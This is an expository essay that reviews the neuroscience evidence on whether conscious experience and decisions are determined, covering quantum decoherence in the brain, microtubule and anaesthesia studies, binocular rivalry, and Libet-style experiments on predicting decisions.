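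Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and not firing. In that state, about a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. Tegmark estimated that a single ion's superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before a collision destroyed it. A collision with any one of the million ions would destroy the neuron's superposition, so it would last a million times less, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The electrical influence of nearby ions alone would destroy it in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

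Tegmark estimated that a quantum superposition in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. His estimate for neurons is far shorter, though people sometimes quote the microtubule figure for them. A spike takes about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, so a superposition of firing and not firing would disappear at least fifteen orders of magnitude too soon to affect it. Tegmark added that even a better-protected quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons.

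Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but say their theory does not require this. They argue that Tegmark also analysed the wrong kind of microtubule state. He considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. In their theory, each atomic nucleus is in two positions separated by only about the width of a nucleus, a distance roughly ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

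That is still far short of the original 25 milliseconds. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, Hagan and colleagues had to assume that layers of ordered water and gel protect the microtubules. The later collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds fits their calculation without this protection, but it requires a superposition across far more tubulins. Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what one would expect. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this objection contains a mistake about temperature.

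Even if Tegmark is right, his calculation does not rule out quantum chance in the brain. Balaguer describes how such chance could work without any lasting superposition. In his account, a single molecular event, such as the movement of one ion, has an undetermined outcome, and whether a synapse releases transmitter or a neuron fires depends on that outcome. In some cases, the person would have had a different thought or made a different choice if the neuron had not fired. The superposition can vanish in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because these effects depend only on which outcome replaces it.

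Tegmark also accepts that accurate simulations of the brain may need a random number generator to decide when some neurons fire. He was arguing against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, which would need lasting superpositions. Henry Stapp, whose theory gives the mind a role in quantum events, replied in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his own proposal relies on rapid decoherence.

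Balaguer argues that there is no good reason to reject his model, but he doesn't claim that there is evidence for it. Measurements on synapses and networks show that transmitter release is unreliable and that one spike can affect many neurons, which makes the model's first steps more plausible. The last step, from a different pattern of spikes to a different experience, remains the least certain.

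### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If Penrose and Hameroff are right, anaesthetics should stop experience by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* locates this effect in oily pockets inside tubulin, where anaesthetic molecules can bind. Supporters also predict that drugs that stabilize microtubules will make animals harder to anaesthetize.

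Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). In repeated sessions, they gave each rat the anaesthetic gas isoflurane and measured how long it took until the rat, placed on its back, could no longer turn over within 30 seconds. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), with an increase in seven of the eight. The researchers who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

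Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might simply have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could account for at most about 40 seconds, and concluded that the drug caused the rest. But without eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the whole effect falls to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes 40. In a separate group of four rats that never received the drug, the average time also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, though over a longer series of about 70 days. However, those rats' times tended to fall when sessions were only two days apart, as in the drug phase of the main experiment. The study therefore provides some evidence that the stabilizer delays anaesthesia, but the effect could be much smaller than 69 seconds.

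In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) used a better design. They randomly assigned male mice to drug or saline groups of 11 or 12 and raised the isoflurane concentration in small steps. The table shows the concentration at which half the mice in each group could no longer turn over.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane, treated mice | Isoflurane, saline group |
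|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilizes them | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made the mice easier to anaesthetize, contrary to the prediction. So did vinblastine, which has the opposite effect on microtubules. Only paclitaxel shifted sensitivity in the predicted direction, but the shift was slight and the drug enters the brain poorly. The solvents may have contributed to some of these differences, because the control mice received plain saline.

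The mouse results support a role for microtubules in anaesthesia, but they contradict the more specific prediction that stabilizers delay it. Supporters have nevertheless treated the results as confirmation. *Conscious active inference II*, a paper from the laboratory that ran the rat study, calls them dramatic confirmation that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang write that the mouse study broadly replicated the rat study.

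Even a clear effect in the predicted direction would not show that the process involved is quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that changes microtubules could affect synapses in ordinary ways. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may be compatible with theories without quantum effects in microtubules.

Experiments on isolated microtubules bear more directly on the quantum claim. Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic energy migration in microtubules*, measured how far energy from absorbed light travels between parts of the microtubule protein. According to Ma and Wang's *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance was 6.6 nanometres without anaesthetics, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang also cite a 2024 study that found cooperative light emission, a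 quantum effect, in large networks of microtubules.

These results suggest that quantum effects occur in microtubules at ordinary temperatures and that anaesthetics can weaken them. But the 6.6-nanometre distance is shorter than one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres long, whereas the theory requires a superposition of billions of units. The experiments also used microtubules outside the brain. None of them tested whether gravity causes collapse or whether collapse causes experience.

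A rival proposal by the physicist Matthew Fisher has failed one of its tests. Fisher suggested that clusters of calcium and phosphate in the brain could protect the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, keeping them entangled for seconds or longer. If so, calcium-43, whose nucleus is slightly magnetic, should affect consciousness differently from ordinary calcium-40. Ma and Wang report a 2020 experiment in which researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains. Injecting either form of calcium reversed the effect, with no significant difference between the two. Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness is yet convincing.

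### Quantum theories without chance

Experience could be deterministic even if a quantum theory of consciousness is correct. Penrose's argument requires a process that no computer could reproduce, but such a process can still be deterministic. A law could assign exactly one outcome to every physical state even if no program could calculate that outcome in every case. If collapses in microtubules followed such a law, the physical state at six o'clock could determine the taste experienced at noon.

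Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, takes the opposite view. He identifies experiences with quantum states of the brain and holds that measurement outcomes are not fixed in advance. On this view, the brain's future depends on undetermined events that involve experience itself. But he assumes an indeterministic reading of quantum mechanics and offers no measurements from neurons to support it.

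## When the same stimulus gives different experiences

Recordings from neurons leave open whether random events in the brain ever change what someone feels. Experiments on perception are the most direct test available. Researchers keep the stimulus constant, wait for the experience to change, and look for something in the brain that predicts the change. Because only the stimulus stays constant, a change in experience is not in itself evidence against determinism. The relevant evidence is how much of the change earlier brain activity can predict.

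### Pictures at the edge of visibility

People may see a very faint picture one time and miss it the next. Koenig and He (2025) analysed two such experiments in *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception*. Both used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. In one, 11 people looked for a faint striped patch that appeared for 33 to 66 milliseconds. The researchers adjusted the patch to each person's threshold, and on average people reported seeing it in 48.9% of trials. In the other, 24 people tried to recognize faint pictures of faces, houses, animals and objects, and succeeded with 44.9% of them.

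Brain activity up to 1.7 seconds before the picture appeared helped to predict whether people would see it. The predictors included the pattern of slow fluctuations (below five cycles per second) across the whole head and the strength of alpha waves (about ten cycles per second). Alpha waves at the back of the head tended to be weaker before patches that people saw, but in the recognition task, stronger alpha waves further forward preceded success.

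The slow fluctuations and the faster rhythms seem to affect perception independently. In the recognition task, Koenig and He removed what the slow fluctuations shared with beta waves (14 to 30 cycles per second), and each signal still predicted the outcome about as well as before. So a researcher who measured only one would have mistaken the other's influence for noise.

Effect sizes in this field are easy to misread. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions* (2021) found that people were more likely to call a touch weak, however strong it was, if their alpha waves had been strong just before it. This shift in bias had a Cohen's d of about 0.49, which means the average shift was about half as large as the spread of shifts across the 32 participants. Cohen's d doesn't measure how well alpha waves predict a single judgement.

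Predictions of single trials can be significantly better than chance and still leave most of the variation unexplained. Suppose someone sees a patch in half the trials, and a program uses their brain activity to predict the outcome correctly 60% of the time, with equal errors in both directions. The correlation between prediction and outcome is then 0.2, so the predictions account for 0.2², or 4%, of the variation. Even a program that was right 80% of the time would leave 64% unexplained.

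### Seeing more, or saying "seen" more often

Brain activity could also predict what people say without predicting what they see. Signal detection theory offers a partial way to separate the two. Researchers include some trials without a stimulus and compare the hit rate H, the share of real stimuli that people report, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of empty trials on which they report one. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Sensitivity and criterion are then

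d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For example, a woman who says "seen" on 50% of trials with a faint patch and 10% of trials with a blank screen has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. If those rates rise to 58% and 14% when her alpha waves are weak, her sensitivity is still 1.28, but her criterion falls to 0.44. She says "seen" more often but is no better at telling a patch from a blank screen.

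Most studies of alpha strength find this pattern, including Benwell, Tagliabue and colleagues' *Prestimulus EEG Power Predicts Conscious Awareness But Not Objective Visual Performance* (2017). In *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity* (2024), people were more likely to report a touch when their alpha waves were weaker, whether or not they had been touched. One exception is *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (2026), which reports that sensitivity depends on the point an alpha wave has reached in its cycle, though it tested only six people. *Trial‐by‐trial co‐variation of pre‐stimulus EEG alpha power and visuospatial bias* found an effect on bias alone, but cautions that failing to detect an effect on sensitivity does not prove there is none.

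The change in the woman's rates doesn't show whether alpha strength affects what people see or only their willingness to say "seen". Her rates would change in the same way if her visual cortex became more excitable and responded more strongly to both patches and blank screens. She would then really see more, including things that weren't there.

Koenig and He have some evidence that false reports can reflect real experiences. Their recognition task included scrambled pictures with no meaningful content, and people said they recognized something in 17.2% of these. In those trials, the category they named matched the original, unscrambled picture 51.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If people had just pressed the wrong button, their answers should not have matched so often. Apparently some features survived the scrambling and made people think they saw a face or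 a house.

*Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making* (2025) found that stronger alpha waves in a network involved in touch and movement made people more cautious about reporting a stimulus. The evidence was weak (p = 0.046), but a change in how people respond would explain an effect in that network at least as well as a change in what they see.

Researchers keep finding new predictors, which is encouraging for a determinist. Pupil size, which tracks alertness, correlated with all the predictive signals in Koenig and He's recognition task. *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* (2020) reports that the heartbeat also affects the perception of faint touches, and that alpha waves do not account for this effect. An indeterminist can accept these findings but hold that the predictors only change the probability of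 seeing. On that view, accuracy should stop improving somewhere below 100%, however much researchers measure. MEG can't show whether this limit exists, because each sensor combines signals from huge numbers of neurons. Recordings from many individual neurons would be a better test, especially if researchers also tracked the eyes, since a small eye movement changes which receptors a constant picture falls on.

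### Images that switch by themselves

People's experience of some images changes even when they can see the image clearly. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, seems to face one way and then the other. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, such as vertical stripes in the left eye and horizontal stripes in the right. Most of the time people see only one of the pictures, and every few seconds the other replaces it, often after a brief mixture of both. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) notes that the two effects probably share some mechanisms, although people have less voluntary control over rivalry.

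The time for which one picture dominates varies a great deal. In *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry* (2019), the average was 2.7 seconds, with a long tail of longer periods. According to Alais and Parker, in *Binocular rivalry produced by temporal frequency differences*, researchers have traditionally described such durations by a gamma distribution, although another curve, the log-normal, fits slightly better. In a gamma distribution, the probability density of a duration t is proportional to

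t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ),

where k sets the shape and θ the timescale. If k = 1, a switch is equally likely at every moment, however long the picture has already lasted, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. Very short durations are then the most common. In rivalry k is greater than 1, so very short durations are rare and the curve has a peak. The probability of a switch therefore depends on how long the current picture has lasted.

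Either a random or a deterministic process could produce a peak. A gamma distribution with k = 4 would result if every switch required four steps in a row, each happening at a random time. A deterministic process with the right mix of starting conditions could produce exactly the same curve.

### Adaptation and noise

In most models of rivalry, two groups of neurons represent the two pictures and inhibit each other. The active group responds less and less, which is called adaptation, until the other group takes over. This process alone would produce fairly regular switches, so modellers used to add a little noise to vary how long each picture is seen.

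Brascamp, van Ee and colleagues (2006), in *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise*, argued that noise does much more than this. They asked four people to report when they saw a mixture of the two pictures, as well as when they saw only one, at 16 combinations of contrast. Sometimes the picture that had just begun to fade came back after the mixture. In some conditions, these returns made up as many as about half of all transitions away from one eye's picture. Three leading models produced far fewer returns and much shorter transitions than people reported.

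The researchers pictured the brain's state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each picture. Adaptation slowly makes the occupied valley shallower, and noise shakes the ball. Near the ridge between the valleys the slope is gentle, so a small shake can decide which way the ball rolls. If only adaptation moved the ball, it could not turn back halfway. Noise alone doesn't work either, because it would make very short durations the most common. *Short term synaptic depression improves information transfer in perceptual multistability* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a model of a different kind of fatigue, in which synapses weaken with use. It produced realistic durations when it combined this weakening with noise.

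In the 2019 study that measured the 2.7-second average, researchers also added noise by making the contrast of the pictures fluctuate at random. This clearly changed how long each experience lasted once the standard deviation of the fluctuations reached about 4% contrast, and rapid fluctuations made short durations more common. So fairly small disturbances can change when someone's experience switches, at least if they enter through the eyes. This makes it more plausible that disturbances inside the brain can do so too, but the experiment did not measure how large those are.

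The noise in these models need not be objective chance. Brascamp and colleagues list possible sources of noise from the retina to the cortex, along with blinks and eye movements. They also mention deterministic chaos, in which a system that follows strict laws amplifies tiny differences until its behaviour looks random. They acknowledge that their analysis could not distinguish such chaos from noise.

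### Looking for chaos

Richards, Wilson and Sommer (1994) had already searched for chaos directly. They reported evidence for it in a range of perceptual tasks and estimated the system's dimension at 3.5. The dimension is roughly the number of variables needed to describe how a system behaves. An endless record of pure noise has no finite dimension, so a low number suggests a fairly simple deterministic process. Sidney Lehky came to the opposite conclusion in *Binocular rivalry is not chaotic* (1995).

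One way to test for chaos is to look for places where a series of durations nearly repeats an earlier one. In a simple chaotic system, the durations that come next should also be similar for a while, so researchers can use what followed the earlier series to predict what will follow the later one. They then shuffle the durations into random order and try again. If they can predict the shuffled durations just as well, the original order shows no sign of chaos.

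*A Neural Chaos Model of Multistable Perception* (2000) simulated a deterministic network that, given an ambiguous stimulus, switched between two interpretations without any random input. When random fluctuations replaced the chaos, the results no longer resembled the experimental data. This shows that chaos could cause perceptual switches, but not that it does. Other models have since reproduced the data using random noise. For example, *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* (2021) fitted a model with 11 parameters to the average durations of percepts, their spread and the correlation between successive durations, at 25 combinations of contrast.

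Lehky's result is evidence against the view that a few variables govern rivalry by strict laws, but it is little evidence against determinism. A brain has billions of neurons, and a deterministic system with that many variables could easily produce durations in which no test finds a pattern. Even if Richards and colleagues were right instead, a small amount of objective chance could still affect the timing of each switch.

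### Brain activity before a switch

In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues (2018) recorded individual neurons in nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The patients released a button as soon as the picture they were seeing began to change. In a comparison condition called replay, the pictures on the screen themselves changed, with the timing copied from the patient's earlier reports. The table shows how long before the report the neurons' average activity changed.

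| Brain area | Rivalry | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate and pre-supplementary motor areas | 1.89 s | 0.13 s |
| Medial temporal lobe | 1.07 s | 0.46 s |
| Supplementary motor area (one patient) | 0.55 s | 0.44 s |

Since people need time to press or release a button, the experience must have changed before they reported it. But slow reactions are unlikely to explain a lead of almost two seconds, because the same areas became active much later during replay. Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues think the early activity helps bring about the switch, but they do not claim it is the first cause. They suggest that a random oscillator deeper in the brain might trigger this activity.

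These figures are averages calculated by working backwards from switches, so they don't show how often the same activity occurs without a switch following. Wilson, Hecker and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Necker-cube reversals may not be that spontaneous*, came closer to prediction. They showed people a version of the Necker cube for one second at a time, with gaps of 0.4 seconds, and asked whether it had reversed since the last showing. Electrical activity on the scalp (EEG) differed most about 0.9 seconds before a reversal, with a large effect size (d = 1.35) across the 15 people they analysed.

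Yet a program trained on each person's EEG could tell only 59% of the time whether a reversal was coming. The figure was 52% in a control condition, where a computer chose when an unambiguous cube would reverse, so the EEG could not contain any warning. Reversals followed only about 28% of the showings, so always guessing "no reversal" would have been right about 72% of the time. The comparison with the control still suggests that the EEG contains some information about the next experience, but very little.

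A determinist would say that the early activity is part of a chain of causes that determines each switch, and that scalp recordings miss most of the chain. An indeterminist would say that adaptation makes a switch increasingly likely, but its exact timing is a matter of chance. The best place to look for a difference between the two views may be the transitions that turn back, which made up 24% of the alternations that Gelbard-Sagiv's patients reported. If recordings from both competing groups of neurons showed early on which transitions would turn back, chance would have a smaller role. If those transitions looked identical to completed ones until the last moment, the cause could be objective chance or a difference too small for the electrodes to detect.

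### Switching under a constant dose of anaesthetic

Animals under a constant dose of anaesthetic also respond differently to the same test at different times. In *Analysis of stochastic fluctuations in responsiveness*, McKinstry-Wu, Wasilczuk and colleagues (2019) kept 20 mice in air with 0.6% isoflurane. After two hours, when the drug had reached a steady level, they tested every three minutes whether each mouse could turn over from its back. The mice succeeded in 44% of the tests on average, and every mouse switched back and forth between responsive and unresponsive. So did all 72 zebrafish larvae kept in a constant concentration of propofol and tested every 30 seconds to see whether a tap startled them. Doctors often assume instead that an average like 44% means some individuals are always responsive at that dose and the rest never are.

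The animals tended to stay in the state they were in, so the results of successive tests were not independent. Let a be the probability that an unresponsive animal is still unresponsive at the next test, and b the probability that a responsive one is still responsive. If the tests were independent, a + b would be 1. The sum was greater than 1, and it was roughly the same for every animal of a species at the same dose, even though some mice responded in fewer than 20% of tests and others in about 70%. For example, a mouse with a = 0.8 and b = 0.7 responds 40% of the time in the long run, and one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 responds 20% of the time, but the sum is 1.5 for both.

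McKinstry-Wu and colleagues explain this with a model of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as in models of rivalry. Individual animals differ in the relative depth of the model's two valleys, which are its stable states, but have about the same amount of noise. Without noise, the model would stay in one valley forever. Unlike the durations in rivalry, the time spent in each state roughly followed an exponential distribution, so an animal was about equally likely to switch however long it had been in its current state.

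Brain recordings show comparable jumps. In *Recovery of consciousness is mediated by a network*, Hudson, Proekt and colleagues (2014) found that neural activity during recovery from anaesthesia settled into one of several distinct patterns, often for minutes, before moving to another, rather than changing smoothly. *Metastability of Neuronal Dynamics during General Anesthesia* (2017) points out that nobody had yet tested whether this happens with other drugs and species. The alternatives to this switching were that activity wanders without settling, or that the dose fixes a single stable pattern.

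An indeterminist would expect the exponential curve if switches happened by pure chance, but many small, unmeasured causes can produce the same curve. Even at a constant dose, an animal's temperature, breathing and alertness can vary. The researchers also repeatedly turned the mice on their backs to test them, which may have affected the results. More detailed recordings could show whether anything predicts the next switch better than the animal's current state does. They would need to cover much of the brain, because *Weakly Correlated Local Cortical State Switches under Anesthesia* (2022) found that separate parts of the cortex switch with only loose coordination, and that their combined activity produces the brain's overall state.

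Responsiveness in animals is also only a proxy for experience. *High throughput modular chambers for rapid evaluation of anesthetic sensitivity* describes the ability to turn over as a common behavioural correlate of consciousness in rodents, but a mouse can't report what it felt, and it is even less clear what a startled zebrafish larva experiences. An animal might still have experiences after losing the ability to turn over, like the unresponsive volunteers who later described vivid experiences under ketamine. Responsiveness fluctuates in human patients as well. McKinstry-Wu and colleagues cite studies in which about 10% briefly woke during surgery and could respond to a spoken command, though far fewer remembered it afterwards. A better experiment would keep human volunteers at a constant dose, record their brain activity throughout, and ask them each time they became responsive again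 what they had just been experiencing.

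## Predicting decisions from earlier brain activity

People also have experiences of deciding, such as a sudden wish to move a hand or a preference for one button over another. If earlier brain states determine these experiences, researchers with good enough recordings should be able to predict a decision before the person is aware of making it. They have done this to a limited extent, and people often cite their results as evidence for determinism.

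### Libet's experiment

Before people move of their own accord, the voltage at the top of the head slowly becomes more negative. This change, called the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested whether people already know by then that they are about to move. Their results come mainly from five students, who repeated the following procedure in series of 40:

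1. The student watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds.
2. After at least one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment they liked, usually with instructions not to plan ahead.
3. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which counted as time zero.
4. Within a few seconds, the student reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move.

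The researchers averaged the brain recordings from each series because they could not measure the readiness potential reliably in a single trial. In separate series, the students reported when they felt themselves move, or when they felt a weak pulse delivered to the hand at unpredictable times.

| Event | Average time, in milliseconds (ms) |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins (12 series with some planning) | −1,025 |
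| Readiness potential begins (20 series with no planning) | −535 |
| Reported wish to move | −204 |
| Reported movement | −86 |
| Reported skin pulse, measured from the actual pulse | −47 |

In the 20 series without planning, the readiness potential began about 350 ms before the reported wish. In five other unplanned series, it began later and the gap was only 87 ms. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

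### Objections to the clock and the readiness potential

The clock reports contain errors. On average, the students placed the skin pulse 47 ms too early and felt themselves move before the muscle was active. If the same error affected the reported wish, the true time would be about 150 ms before the movement, which would make the gap larger. But nobody can check this, because there is no independent way to time a wish. The reports also depended on the order of the tasks. Students who had first timed their movements placed their wishes about 50 ms earlier than those who had not.

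*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) describes several ways such clocks mislead. For example, people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which makes their reports too late. The method also assumes that an experience begins at a single moment. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) argues that an intention becomes conscious gradually, and that people report only its final stage.

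It is also unclear what the readiness potential measures. Guggisberg and Mottaz cite studies that found similar potentials when people were expecting a stimulus, and even before they decided not to move. The timing also depends on which signal is measured. When people chose which hand to move, the part of the potential specific to one hand began about 800 ms before the movement, and people reported deciding about 350 ms before it. But Guggisberg and colleagues found that fast oscillations in the motor cortex first distinguished left from right only 194 ms before the movement, no earlier than people reported their intention.

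A 2026 paper, *The performance of mind*, adds that Libet's students had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began. On this view, only their awareness of the movement's exact timing came late.

### Predicting left or right several seconds ahead

Libet's students always made the same movement, so his recordings could not show whether earlier brain activity predicts what someone will choose. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had people choose between a left and a right button in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks neural activity slowly and indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Participants watched letters that changed every half second, pressed either button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter they had seen when they decided. They pressed a button after about 22 seconds on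 average, and reported making 88.6% of their decisions within the last second before the press.

The researchers trained a program to recognize patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses. Signals from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the choice 7 seconds before the person reported making it. Because the scanner's signal lags behind neural activity, the activity may have come as much as 10 seconds before. A region further back also predicted the choice. In both regions, the pattern of activity predicted the choice, but the average level of activity did not rise. Errors in reading a clock are much too small to explain these lead times.

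The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Guggisberg and Mottaz give their accuracy as 55–60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner aimed at the front of the brain. They selected 12 people who had used both buttons reasonably evenly in earlier tests, and analysed data from 11 of them. Choices became predictable about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and accuracy peaked at 57% just before the decision. In questionnaires, nobody reported having thought about the decisions in advance. The result broadly confirms the first study, although the predictive region was in the left hemisphere instead of the right.

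### How much information 60% accuracy provides

If someone is equally likely to press either button, the uncertainty about their choice is 1 bit. Suppose a program is right with probability p, whichever button the person presses. Its prediction then provides

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At 60% accuracy this is 0.029 bits, so the prediction removes about 3% of the uncertainty and leaves 97%.

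The table compares this accuracy with others. The single-neuron figure comes from work by Fried and colleagues, as described by Guggisberg and Mottaz. Fried's group predicted left and right choices from neurons' firing more than a second before people reported an intention.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Information, out of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0 |
| Bode and colleagues, best result | 57% | 0.014 |
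| Soon and colleagues, upper figure | 60% | 0.029 |
| Single neurons | about 70% | 0.12 |
| For comparison | 90% | 0.53 |
| For comparison | 99% | 0.92 |

As with predictions of whether someone will see a faint picture, the low accuracy of predictions from brain scans could reflect either chance or the limits of the recordings. A majority vote among 130 signals, each right 60% of the time and with independent errors, would be right about 99% of the time. But nobody has found such a set of signals seconds before a decision.

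### The influence of earlier choices

People are bad at choosing at random, so their last choice often helps predict the next. Lages and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the scans might simply have picked up a trace of the previous choice. A program that detected this trace could predict the next choice better than chance even if the brain had not yet begun to prepare it.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, agreed that the choices were not perfectly random. A program given only a person's previous choice and slight preference for one button could predict the next choice with 62–64% accuracy. This is at least as accurate as the predictions from brain scans, but 63% accuracy provides only about 0.05 bits of information about each choice.

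However, they pointed out that a trace of the previous choice would have to be very clear to explain the results. Suppose the previous choice predicts the next one 63% of the time, and a scan identifies the previous choice correctly with probability q. The scan then predicts the next choice correctly with probability 0.63q + 0.37(1 − q). For this to reach 60%, q would have to be about 0.88. So if the scans had picked up only a trace of the previous choice, they should have identified that choice far more accurately than the next one.

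The researchers tested this by training the program to identify the previous choice from the same activity. It did no better than chance, and significantly worse than for the upcoming choice. This is good evidence against a simple leftover signal, but a longer history of choices could still have shaped the activity. Soon and colleagues themselves think that brain activity in one trial must influence the next.

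Which explanation is right matters little for determinism. A trace of the last choice is an earlier physical state, just as unconscious preparation is, so either would count as a partial cause of the next choice, though neither comes close to determining it.

### How noise can look like preparation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that the readiness potential does not reflect a decision that the brain has already made. In their model, a level of activity x drifts up and down, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δt, it changes by

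Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here, I is a constant push that represents the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls high activity back down. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve at each step and c sets the strength of the noise.

In simulations with I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, the push alone would raise x to I/k = 0.22 and leave it there, so the person would never move. But the noise makes x vary around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so x eventually crosses the threshold even if nothing special happens a second or two before.

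The slow rise appears when researchers line up many trials at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. At that moment, x is at the threshold in every trial, because reaching the threshold triggers the movement. Just before, x must have been close to the threshold, since it cannot change much in an instant. Further back, it could have been almost anywhere, so the average is nearer its usual level. If we ignore the condition that x had not crossed the threshold earlier, the average excess over the usual level t seconds before the movement is e^(−kt) times the excess at the movement. With k = 0.5, 61% of the excess remains one second before the movement and 37% two seconds before.

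Similarly, if someone took the week before each summer's hottest day and averaged the temperatures across summers, the average would rise towards that day. This would not mean that anything a week earlier had made it certain which day would be the hottest.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with unpredictable sounds and asking them to respond quickly. If activity happened to be near the threshold when a sound came, the response should be fast. As predicted, a slow negative shift preceded fast responses and began well before the sound, although nobody could have been preparing for it.

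On this account, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this happens about 150 ms before the movement, close to when Libet's students reported wishing to move. The early part of the readiness potential would then not be evidence that the brain decides long before the person does.

A competing model has no noise during the trial. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) simulated a "linear ballistic accumulator", in which activity rises in a straight line. Its starting level and slope vary from trial to trial, but within a trial they determine when the person will move. Like the noisy model, it produced realistic waiting times and readiness potentials, and it predicts faster responses when activity is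 nearer the threshold. The usual evidence therefore does not show whether the timing of a movement depends on noise during the wait or on conditions at its start.

### Interrupting people before they move

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tried to distinguish between these models without using a clock. They recruited 24 students and analysed the readiness potential in the 20 who showed a clear one. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, at a random time, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move.

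If the early readiness potential reflects a conscious intention, it should be stronger before tones that students answered with "yes" than before those they answered with "no". The researchers found no such difference, and the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one (Bayes factor 0.091). A clear build-up did precede tones that came too late for the student to stop. Adding these trials to the "yes" trials produced a misleading difference, which may explain why some earlier studies had found one.

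Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several models of what happens before a movement and combined them with different accounts of how people know whether they are preparing to move.

| Model of the build-up | Basis for answering "yes" | Difference predicted before the tone? |
|---|---|---|
| An unconscious decision starts a steady rise | The decision has already occurred | Yes |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | Level at the tone, or slope just after it | Yes |
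| Stochastic accumulator | Level at the tone | Yes |
| Stochastic accumulator | Slope just after the tone | Almost none |
| Accumulator fed by slowly varying "pink" noise | Level at the tone, or slope just after it | Yes |

The only model that matched the results was the stochastic accumulator in which students answer based on whether their activity is rising or falling after the tone. In that model, the tone prompts students to check this direction rather than consult an intention they already had, and the direction depends mostly on noise that arrives after the tone.

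This is weaker support for the model than the table suggests, because every model would predict no difference if the students' answers depended on something unrelated to the readiness potential. The slope after the tone should also have differed between "yes" and "no" trials, but the researchers could not see this difference in the recordings, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it. They found weaker rhythms of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex before "yes" answers (p = 0.004), but the Bayes factor was 0.71, which is inconclusive.

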